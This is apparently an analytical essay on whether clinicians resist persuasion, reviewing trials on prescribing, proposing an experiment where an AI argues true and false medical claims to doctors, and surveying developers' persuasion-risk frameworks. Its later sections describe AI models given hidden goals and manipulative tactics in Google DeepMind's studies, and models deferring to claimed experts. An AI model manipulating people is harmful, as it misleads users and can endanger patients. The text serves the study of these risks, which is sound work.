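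*Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2026) updates a Cochrane review of tailored programmes and covers 79 trials. Compared with doing nothing, these programmes multiplied the odds of recommended practice by 1.34. If professionals were following the guideline half of the time, that would raise the rate to about 57 per cent. Compared with programmes that weren't tailored, they multiplied the odds by 1.49, which would raise the rate from 50 to about 60 per cent. Oddly, the estimated benefit is larger against other programmes than against nothing, but the two figures come from different sets of trials and are best read as rough estimates of a small benefit.

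Careful tailoring can also fail. *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention to improve the management* reports on an English obesity programme that did not improve care, even though its designers had investigated the obstacles in detail. They found many obstacles but had no reliable way to tell which mattered most. Anyone trying to persuade doctors by profiling them would face the same difficulty.

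### Letters to doctors who prescribe a lot

Letters are cheap, and researchers can test them on doctors who never volunteered for a study. For *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016) worked with Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. They identified 1,525 professionals who prescribed far more opioids and other tightly controlled drugs than others in the same state and specialty, about five times as many on average. A randomly chosen half received a letter with text and graphs showing how unusual their prescribing was.

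Over the next 90 days, the letters had no detectable effect, and the data make a reduction of more than 1.4 per cent unlikely. Sacarny and colleagues had thought a letter might educate prescribers, make them feel they had broken a professional norm, or make them fear an audit, although it mentioned no penalty. But someone who prescribes five times as much as their peers probably knows it already, and those who profit from overprescribing don't lack information. Investigators had previously looked into 21 per cent of the group for fraud or abuse.

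A later Medicare trial used firmer letters, this time about quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to agitated patients with dementia despite its risks. It covered 5,055 primary care doctors, roughly the top 5 per cent of prescribers. Half received three letters over six months saying that their prescribing was high and that Medicare was reviewing it. The others received letters about an unrelated regulation.

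Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, followed these doctors' patients with dementia. The warning letters reduced quetiapine use by 6.7 per cent in nursing homes and 14.8 per cent among patients in the community. Doctors didn't noticeably switch patients to other antipsychotics, and the researchers found no sign of harm to patients.

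The letters mentioned a review, which suggests that doctors' incentives changed. But fear of a review should fade if none follows, and the reduction in the community lasted nearly four years after the first letter. Perhaps the letters made doctors reconsider the drug, or perhaps patients who had stopped taking it never restarted. We also don't know which difference made these letters succeed where the opioid letter failed, because the trials differed in the number of letters, the warning, the drug and the doctors.

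### News of a patient's death

Jason Doctor of the University of Southern California and his colleagues tried a more personal letter, as NIH's *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior* (2018) describes. They identified 170 people in one Californian county who had died of an overdose, and 861 clinicians who had prescribed to them. Half of the clinicians received a letter from the deputy medical examiner, the official who investigates deaths. The letter named the patient and offered supportive advice on safer prescribing.

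Over the following three months, these clinicians' patients filled prescriptions for 9.7 per cent less opioid than the control group's. Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, found that the difference was still 7.1 per cent at 4 to 12 months, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to 14 per cent.

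Opioid prescribing fell even among those who received no letter. Between the year before the letters and the later follow-up, the adjusted weekly average dropped by 57 per cent in the control group and 60 per cent among those who received one. Without a control group, the whole 60 per cent drop would have been attributed to the letter.

The letter may well have changed how safe doctors believed opioids to be. Doctors see the patients who come back for another prescription and may never hear about those who die, so their experience makes opioids look safer than they are. However, one death is little evidence about a drug's average risk, and a 10 per cent cut in prescribing seems a large response to it. Doctor et al. suggest that the letter also made harm easier to imagine, carried authority and made doctors feel observed.

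In a second trial, the researchers sent some clinicians this letter and others a version with a plan for what to do when their next patient came in with pain. Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) report in *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* that the plan reduced the amount of opioid dispensed by a further 12.9 per cent. The exact size is uncertain, since the paper's adjusted weekly averages imply a gap of about a quarter between the groups. Both letters reported the death and gave guidance on prescribing. The plan mainly told doctors when to use that guidance, so the extra reduction probably came from a change of habit.

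### Drug company promotion

In trials of education and feedback, researchers nearly always try to persuade professionals to follow guidelines. Drug company marketing is more relevant to a persuader with its own agenda, because the companies are promoting their own products. But they don't assign sales visits at random, which makes the effect of the visits harder to isolate.

*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (2026) reviews ten American studies of how doctors' dealings with drug companies relate to their prescribing for pain. The studies drew on the same few national databases and often the same years, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would. In one of them, Hadland and colleagues (2018) found that doctors who received opioid-related payments in 2014 had 9.3 per cent more opioid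 claims in 2015 than doctors who received none.

Companies may target doctors who already prescribe their drugs or seem likely to start, in which case some of the 9.3 per cent would have appeared without any promotion. We also can't tell from payment records why promotion caused the rest. A sales representative who brings lunch also brings brochures, and the doctor may respond to the information, feel grateful, or remember the brand name when the next patient complains of pain.

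### Forecasters who would not budge

Studies outside medicine have measured belief directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI. About half were experts on these risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events months or years ahead. For several months they made forecasts, argued in teams and read one another's reasoning, and they could win prizes for being persuasive.

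The two groups hardly converged, and they disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The gap is only 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' odds were eight times as high, so a test scored in points could have made the groups appear to nearly agree.

The tournament is a reason not to assume that more argument always means more persuasion. Neither side could check who was right about 2100, and both had probably heard the main arguments before. Each side could also discount the other's credentials, since the experts knew the subject but the superforecasters had the better record of prediction.

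### Policymakers and new evidence

Professionals change their estimates when they see new data. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops organised by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme before and after seeing a study's results. This method recorded how certain they were as well as their best guess.

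Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayesian updating, which gives a precise study more weight than an imprecise one. The participants distinguished too little between the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, they might have moved 60 per cent of the way towards a precise study's result and 40 per cent towards an imprecise one's, when the correct shifts were 80 and 20 per cent. They also moved further for good news than for bad. Afterwards they were overconfident, giving ranges 31 per cent narrower than Bayesian updating would have produced.

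Officials started out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain despite knowing the programmes less well. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the new evidence. With 162 workshop participants divided into three groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it does not support the idea that researchers, who read such studies for a living, are immune to errors that a persuader could exploit. A chatbot could exploit these errors without lying, for instance by quoting encouraging results from small trials.

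Vivalt and Coville also found a partial remedy. People paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of participants in a study instead of a margin of error.

Evidence can change policy as well as belief. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the researchers also gave the mayors template letters, so some may have acted because the templates made it easy.

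### What to expect when AI does the persuading

The table shows the effects on clinicians. The first three rows give effects on decisions in percentage points and the rest give changes in the amount prescribed, so the two sets aren't comparable.

| Method | Typical effect | What probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Academic detailing, prescribing only (Cochrane) | 4.8 points | Belief, with some help from reminders |
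| Audit and feedback (Cochrane) | 2.7 points (median) or 6.2 (weighted average) | Belief about one's own practice |
| Tailored programmes, compared with none (*Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*) | About 7 points, starting from 50 per cent | Practical obstacles and habit |
| One letter about opioids (Sacarny and colleagues) | None detected | Nothing detectable |
| Three warning letters about quetiapine (Harnisch and colleagues) | 7 to 15 per cent less | Incentive, perhaps also belief |
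| Letter about a patient's death (Doctor and colleagues) | 7 to 10 per cent less | Belief about harm, and a sense of being observed |
| Plan added to that letter (Doctor and colleagues) | A further 13 per cent less | Habit |
| Opioid payments (Hadland and colleagues) | 9 per cent more, not necessarily caused by the payments | Unclear |

A reasonable first guess is that an AI system arguing for a change in treatment would change between 0 and 10 per cent of doctors' real decisions, most likely around 3 to 6 per cent. The figure might be lower for a false claim, because nearly all of these programmes argued for what the guidelines recommended, so a doctor who looked up the claim would find support for it.

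A change this small can result from a large change in belief. Suppose doctors' estimates of the chance that a drug will help a particular patient are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and each doctor prescribes it if their estimate is above 50. A persuader raises every estimate by 10 points, about what AI achieves with the public. Only the tenth of doctors who started between 40 and 50 move above the threshold. If habit or the patient's wishes stop half of them from prescribing the drug, the prescribing rate rises by 5 points. The modest results of academic detailing therefore don't prove that doctors are harder to persuade than survey participants.

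Researchers could overstate an AI's influence in practice if they measure a doctor's opinion right after one short chat. By the time a suitable patient arrives, the doctor may have forgotten the argument or heard a better one from a colleague.

It could also understate that influence, because doctors in an experiment use a chatbot they don't know and won't use again. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* describes an older trial with 435 physicians, in which those who received more return visits from a pharmacist changed their prescribing more. The benefit of repetition remains uncertain, because doctors who liked the advice may have been readier to accept another visit, and the feedback trials suggest the opposite. Trust probably matters too, since feedback worked better when a colleague the recipient knew supported it. A doctor who has used the same AI system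 for a year may come to trust it as they would such a colleague, much as the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of their tool's findings over time.

AI can also give advice at a better time. Doctors hear from pharmacists or receive letters days or weeks before they see a relevant patient, and the trial of planning prompts suggests that much of the advice's influence is lost in between. A doctor who asks a chatbot about the patient in the room gets the advice just before writing the prescription.

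## Designing a test that compares experts with laypeople

A study could test whether expertise protects people against AI persuasion by having clinicians and laypeople rate the same claims before and after talking with an AI system instructed to persuade them. It would be hard to recruit enough clinicians and to separate the effect of their expertise from the other ways they differ from the public.

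### Claims inside and outside medicine

Doctors have more schooling than most survey participants, and they may differ in age or be more sceptical of chatbots in general. If AI moved laypeople 10 points on medical claims and doctors only 4, any of these differences could explain the gap.

To separate medical knowledge from the rest, both groups should also judge claims about a subject that neither knows well, such as tax law. Schooling and scepticism should affect how clinicians respond to claims about tax as well as medicine, while medical training should matter only for medicine. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves the part that comes from expertise:

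expertise effect = (clinicians' persuasive effect − laypeople's, on medical claims) − (clinicians' persuasive effect − laypeople's, on non-medical claims)

Suppose AI shifts laypeople's views on tax by 10 points and clinicians' by 8, a gap of −2 points. If the gap on medicine is −6 points, the expertise effect is the difference between the two gaps, or −4 points. The other 2 points come from traits that clinicians bring to any subject.

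Clinicians probably also care more about medicine than about tax, so the 4 points could reflect motivation as well as knowledge. A short quiz before the conversations would show whether clinicians who know more about a topic change their views less than equally interested colleagues. The quiz should also cover tax, because if clinicians score higher than laypeople on the tax questions, the tax claims aren't a fair comparison.

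### Choosing the claims

The test should include some settled claims, half true and half false, so that researchers can tell good judgement from stubbornness. It should also include contested claims, such as the claim that screening healthy men for prostate cancer does more good than harm. For contested claims, software should choose at random which side the AI argues. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of one side's better arguments for a difference between the groups.

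Doctors already know the answer to many settled claims, and a rating of 97 out of 100 for a true claim can rise only 3 points. It's better to include both settled claims and claims that doctors are unsure about, report them separately, and give the results in log-odds as well as points. Restricting the study to the uncertain claims would discard those on which doctors' knowledge is strongest and make expertise look less protective than it is.

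The study also needs many claims, because results can vary by topic. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues. If the gap between clinicians and laypeople has a standard deviation of 4 points across medical claims, a study with four claims would estimate the average gap with a standard error of at least 2 points (4/√4), however many people took part. With 40 claims, that minimum falls to 0.6 points. Each participant could judge a few claims drawn at random.

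### Three arms

Software would randomly assign each participant to one of three arms. In the first, the AI tries to persuade them. In the second, they chat with the same AI about an unrelated subject, which provides the no-advice group that the Qazi trial lacked. In the third, they read a text containing the arguments the AI uses in conversation.

Having some participants read the AI's arguments instead of talking to it shows whether conversation itself makes the AI more persuasive. A doctor may dismiss a written argument but be persuaded when the AI answers each objection. Since the arguments will vary from one conversation to the next, each reader should get the arguments from an earlier participant's conversation, rewritten as plain prose. Clinicians will probably ask harder questions and hear more technical answers, so some laypeople should read arguments from clinicians' conversations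 and some clinicians should read arguments from laypeople's. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might come from what the AI told them rather than what they knew.

Readers in the third arm should also know that an AI wrote the text, just as people in the first arm know they are talking to one, because the way a text is presented can affect how persuasive it is. In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues gave the control group one-sided cards and presented the ones about health as reviews from a focus group. AI did worse against the cards in health than in finance or public policy. In health, people who talked with a model that had no instructions to manipulate were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards. The researchers suggest that the focus-group framing may have made the health cards unusually convincing.

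The persuasive AI may also decline to argue for false medical claims. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models, including one that asked for paragraphs supporting false claims. Depending on the model, between 12 and 84 per cent of these paragraphs openly or indirectly declined to argue for the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. If a model did this in a study of clinicians, doctors could look resistant to persuasion when the model had not tried to persuade them.

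Researchers can't simply drop the conversations in which the AI declined to argue for a claim. The AI might decline more often with doctors who challenge it, in which case the remaining conversations would not be comparable between groups. Researchers should use a pilot to find a model and instructions that reliably produce an argument for every claim, and the final results should include how often the AI failed to produce one.

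### How many people?

The size of the study depends on how much ratings vary. Suppose they have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points after adjustment for each person's first rating. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect that doesn't. Under the normal distribution, these choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96, which add up to 2.8. To detect a difference between two arms:

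people per arm = 2 × SD² × 2.8² / effect²

Detecting a 6-point effect among clinicians would require about 174 participants per arm (2 × 400 × 7.84 / 36), or 522 for three arms.

Comparing clinicians who use the persuasive AI with clinicians who have the neutral chat only shows whether AI persuades clinicians. Showing that AI persuades clinicians less than it persuades laypeople requires comparing its effects on the two groups, and each estimated effect has its own error. This comparison needs four groups, with clinicians and laypeople each split between the persuasive AI and the neutral chat.

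people per cell = 4 × SD² × 2.8² / difference²

To detect a 3-point difference, the study needs 4 × 400 × 7.84 / 9, or about 1,394 people per cell, for a total of 5,576, half of them clinicians. The number per cell is eight times the earlier figure because halving the effect quadruples the sample and comparing two effects doubles it.

Laypeople are much easier to recruit than clinicians, so the study could include more of them. With four laypeople for every clinician, it would need about 871 clinicians per arm instead of 1,394. However many laypeople it included, it would still need at least 697 clinicians per arm, because adding laypeople doesn't reduce the uncertainty about clinicians.

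Given these numbers, a finding of "no significant difference" from a few dozen clinicians is weak evidence that clinicians and laypeople are equally persuadable. A study with 20 clinicians in each of two arms would have about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real 6-point effect. Suppose it found that AI moved clinicians 10 points, the same as laypeople. The margin of error on the clinicians' effect would be about 12 points, so they could be immune to AI or twice as persuadable as laypeople. To conclude that the groups are alike, researchers should decide in advance what difference would matter, such as 3 points, and show that the data rule out anything larger.

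Some comparisons of experts and laypeople are smaller still. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. A persuasion study with groups of that size and the same standard deviation could reliably detect only a difference of about 31 points or more between the groups' ratings.

### Several claims per person

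Researchers can get more from each clinician by asking about several claims. But eight answers from one doctor are worth less than one answer from each of eight doctors, because someone who is easy to persuade on one claim is likely to be easy to persuade on the next. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if a person's answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. With m claims per person:

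people needed = people needed with one claim each × (1 + (m − 1) × correlation) / m

The table assumes a correlation of 0.2, a guess that a pilot should check. The times assume 14-minute conversations, which were typical in the 2026 experiments.

| Medical claims per person | Conversation time | People per arm for a 6-point effect | People per cell for a 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 minutes | 174 | 1,394 |
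| 2 | 28 minutes | 105 | 836 |
| 4 | 56 minutes | 70 | 558 |
| 8 | 112 minutes | 52 | 418 |

At this correlation, the study needs at least a fifth of the original number of people, however many claims each person judges. Having each clinician judge four claims instead of one reduces the number of clinicians needed by 60 per cent, but each clinician takes four times as long, so the study takes more of their time in total.

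Four medical and four non-medical claims, spread over two sessions, seem a reasonable compromise. The non-medical claims add time but require no extra people. Comparing each person's answers on the two kinds of claim cancels out their general readiness to be persuaded, and at a correlation of 0.2 this gain exactly offsets the error that the non-medical claims add. With 558 people per cell, or 1,674 clinicians across three arms, the study could therefore detect a 3-point expertise effect, provided that general readiness affects both kinds of claim equally.

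Earlier claims can affect how participants respond to later ones. A doctor who catches the AI in a lie, for example, may distrust it for the rest of the study. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study averaged almost three conversations each. The researchers adjusted for how many conversations each person had already had, and found that AI's advantage also held in people's first session. The new study should randomise the order of claims and make the same first-session check.

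A test can collect many answers but few informative ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. The physician was right and the AI wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions.

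In 23 of those 48, the physician thought that at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer, and 15 of the 23 switched to a wrong answer, compared with two of the other 25. But doctors who already found the AI's answer tempting may have judged its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues recommend varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately. A persuasion study could do this by randomly giving the AI's false claims either no source or a real source on the same topic that doesn't support them. Since half of the settled claims would be false, it would also collect far more cases in which the AI is wrong.

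### Recruiting clinicians

For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues recruited mainly through Sermo, an online network that verifies its members are physicians. Sermo emailed 7,900 dermatologists, offering them $10 each, and 10,000 primary care physicians, offering them $5 each. In total, 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians completed the experiment. Some of them had come by other routes, so roughly 3 per cent of those emailed took part. The task was short and partly a game, with digital fireworks for correct diagnoses and a comparison with other physicians at the end.

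If 3 per cent of invited clinicians take part, recruiting 1,674 would take about 56,000 invitations. The study should therefore recruit family doctors and general internists from several countries, rather than clinicians from one specialty, and choose claims about topics they should all know, such as how to treat high blood pressure.

A network's licence check shows that someone is a doctor but not how much they know. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a study that scored 41 users of a training website by their correct answers in its introductory levels, then divided them into low, medium and high experience. The quiz could be used to group doctors in the same way, and would also catch some people who had borrowed a colleague's account. Researchers should screen nurses, pharmacists and medical students out of the lay group. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*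 excluded medical students in advance because they are neither clearly expert nor clearly lay.

Paying 1,674 clinicians for two hours each at the $100 an hour that Prolific recommends would cost about $335,000. Paying the same number of laypeople $16.50 an hour for the same time would cost about $55,000. Higher pay might make clinicians more careful, so researchers could pay a few hundred randomly chosen laypeople the clinicians' rate and see whether it changes how much the AI persuades them. No participant's pay should depend on agreeing with the AI.

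Some busy doctors will also drop out. In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants left after being matched with a partner, and in two experiments dropout differed between arms. If sceptical doctors leave the persuasion arm early, the AI will look more persuasive than it is. Researchers should check whether their conclusion still holds under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left.

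### Participants who ask another AI

Some participants will check the AI's claims with another chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and Akbulut and colleagues barred people from leaving the browser window. Neither measure stops participants from using a chatbot on their phones. Chanda and colleagues told physicians not to consult outside sources, but could not verify that they complied.

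Researchers shouldn't ban all participants from looking things up, even if they could enforce the ban, because checking claims is one of the main ways expertise might protect people. They could allow half the experts and half the laypeople to look things up, and tell the rest not to. If clinicians resist false claims only when they can check them, hospitals should make checking quick. At the end, researchers should ask everyone what they consulted and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

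### Telling clinicians things that are false

The study would try to convince doctors of false medical claims, which could lead them to harm patients. Akbulut and colleagues reduced this kind of danger by inventing the health supplements that their AI recommended. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to complete a quiz about it. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised their study.

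The false claims in a study of expertise should be about real medicine, because nobody has prior knowledge of invented treatments. They should also be claims that could do little damage if a doctor briefly believed them. It might be acceptable to claim that one mild painkiller works slightly faster than another, but not that a dangerous drug combination is safe.

Doctors should take part when they are off duty, and the test should not involve any real patient's care. Before each session ends, researchers should show them which claims were false, link to the evidence, and ask a question about each claim to check that they have understood. Researchers also need a way to send corrections to anyone who closes the browser early.

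Correcting the false claims prevents researchers from measuring how long belief in them lasts, but leaving doctors misinformed for a month would be indefensible. Researchers can still use a follow-up to measure how long persuasion lasts on true and contested claims. They can also check whether the corrections worked, and repeat them for anyone who still believes a false claim.

Warning participants during consent that some of the AI's claims may be false is fairer to them, but clinicians might use the warning better than laypeople can, which would widen the gap between the two groups. Chanda and colleagues did not mention in their invitation that some of the AI's answers were wrong, while Groh and colleagues told physicians that their AI was not perfectly accurate. Since doctors already know that chatbots make mistakes, a general warning still seems worthwhile.

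The transcripts would need protection too. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of theirs, partly because conversations labelled with how much they changed people's views could help train more persuasive models. A collection of false arguments that had convinced doctors would be even more dangerous.

### Students, specialists and self-rated experts

Medical students are easier to recruit than physicians, and Xu and colleagues found twice as many of them. Including students as a middle group would help show whether resistance grows steadily with training. But they lack the years of practice that may give experts both the judgement that protects them and the overconfidence that makes them ignore good arguments. A study of students alone could therefore misjudge either effect.

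Comparing specialists with general doctors avoids most differences in education. Groh and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion and all of a physician's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists put the AI's suggestion first in 10 per cent of cases and primary care physicians did so in 14 per cent. When the AI was wrong but their own first diagnosis was right, both groups adopted its suggestion less than 2 per cent of the time. But two groups of doctors are likely to differ less than doctors and laypeople do, so detecting the difference would take even more participants.

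Members of the public who rate themselves as experts cost little to recruit, but some overestimate their knowledge, so a test can't use them in place of clinicians.

### Can language models play the experts?

The cheapest substitute for a real cardiologist would be a language model instructed to answer as an experienced one. Researchers could run thousands of conversations overnight without misleading any doctors. Seven of the nine automated persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared already use simulated people.

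The nine tests mostly produced different rankings of which models were most persuasive. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged only 0.25 among the eight reliable tests. The simulated person was not the main reason, since the rankings in two tests stayed similar when a different company's model played that role, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83.

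Changing the simulated person's character made a bigger difference. One test asked models to persuade two characters to eat less meat, one easy to persuade and the other hard. The model rankings for the two characters had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do somewhat worse with the other. Each ranking rested on only 40 conversations per model, so some disagreement was likely by chance. Still, the result is a bad sign for simulated experts, because researchers would create them by changing the character's description.

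Professional labels also strongly affect models' answers. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* reports that GPT-4o adopted a different answer 2.0 per cent of the time when told that a medical student had chosen it, and 12.8 per cent of the time when told that a specialist in the field had. When told that three physicians agreed on a particular wrong answer, GPT-4o changed 22.0 per cent of its correct answers. It changed only 0.7 per cent when the message also mentioned a guideline that supported its original answer, without showing it the guideline.

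The models in that paper were giving their own opinions, not simulating doctors. But if a label can make a model defer to someone else, calling the model a "senior cardiologist" may make it defend its own view without adding to its knowledge of the heart. A model simulating a layperson has extensive medical knowledge that it must avoid using. Any gap between the two simulated groups would then mostly reflect the model's assumptions about experts and laypeople, rather than how real ones behave, which the study is meant to measure.

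Simulated people can also change the persuader's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that their AI used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic conversations than with real participants, probably because simulated and real people behave differently in conversation.

Simulated clinicians would still be useful for a pilot. They could reveal confusing claims and show how often the AI declines to argue, before any doctor spends two hours on the test. Once real clinicians have taken part, researchers could run the simulated ones on the same claims and compare the results claim by claim. If the results matched closely for both true and false claims, simulated clinicians could help screen later models, with occasional checks against real doctors.

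## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards to use and whether to release the model. Persuasion tests have mostly measured how much models change the public's views, but some of the harm developers worry about would come from models persuading officials, doctors and other professionals.

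### How developers treat persuasion

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", adding to expected harm on a severe scale. Before launching such a model, the company reviews a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk. In April 2026, the company added lower warning levels in some domains to catch less extreme risks sooner.

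An election or a hospital pharmacy could be a high-stakes context, but the announcement doesn't specify which contexts the company has identified or how far beliefs would have to move. King (2026) calls the level exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

OpenAI used to include persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the process by which it tests models for severe risks before release. A model at the old framework's highest level of persuasion risk could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

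OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

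OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and laws for identifying the source of AI-generated content. It now relies on its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, collects reactions to OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion risk through its terms of service rather than testing before release. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical weapon. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies stopped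 prioritising risks just as their models came close to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a fellow there, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people who know little about AI.

Radsch argues that the danger depends on who is listening. This applies to professionals too, because although they may be harder to fool than children, their mistakes can harm many other people.

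*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, concludes that persuasion must have failed the last criterion because OpenAI regards the harm as reversible. The commentary objects that people may not try to reverse the harm if a model has persuaded them not to. For example, a safety reviewer who wrongly believes that a system is safe has no reason to order another test.

Evidence on experts could also affect judgements of severity. Moving voters a few points on a tax policy is unlikely to kill thousands of people, but persuading the right engineer or official might. OpenAI's framework already allows for something similar in another research category, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. That category includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. The targets would often be employees at work.

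### European rules and the people in the tests

European rules define manipulation mainly by its results. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft of the code, which no longer required testing for disinformation and threats to democracy but made it something developers could choose to consider.

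If dangerous capabilities are defined by their outcomes, it matters whom a model persuades. A false claim about a drug dose might do no harm if a history teacher believes it but a great deal if a hospital pharmacist does. A test that measures only belief change in the public would not detect that difference.

Developers' published tests have used people who were easy to recruit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risk domains, but the underlying research used crowd workers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a test from OpenAI's system card for o1. Contractors rated arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and placed GPT-4o's at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. The contractors rated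 the quality of the arguments, not whether they were persuaded by them. Linch also cites a 2024 Anthropic test in which a Claude 3 model did about as well as humans.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The study by Akbulut and colleagues gives the most detailed public account of how a developer tests for manipulation. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, one on each of three topics in each of three countries: the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

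In the public policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue, such as whether the US government should fund public broadcasters. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer risks.

About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read one-sided information cards.

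The researchers counted how many people who initially leaned against the favoured option changed sides. Among those who were neutral or already leaned towards it, they counted how many moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
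| Public policy, changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy, strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance, changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health, changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |

The experiments also measured behaviour. In public policy, about 40 per cent of people who talked with either model were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34 per cent of those who read the cards. In finance, about 61 per cent staked a real bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards. The models had no clear effect on donations to a political cause or requests for financial advice. In the health experiments, they had no clear effect on whether people asked for a health adviser or gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement.

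Telling the model to manipulate people made it use manipulative tactics much more often but made it little more persuasive. In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of its responses contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. But the two versions differed significantly in only 3 of the 12 comparisons of beliefs and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts therefore can't replace measuring changes in real people's beliefs and behaviour.

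### Do the results carry over to professions?

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one subject or country may not hold in another. Compared with the cards, AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Developers who had tested it only on investments would have greatly overestimated its success with supplements.

The cards explain much of this contrast, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Among people the model was told to manipulate, the share who strengthened their belief was highest in health, at 59 per cent, and lowest in finance, at 49 per cent. AI looks more persuasive in finance than in health because the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17 per cent of people in finance, compared with 58 per cent in health. The study had no neutral control group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

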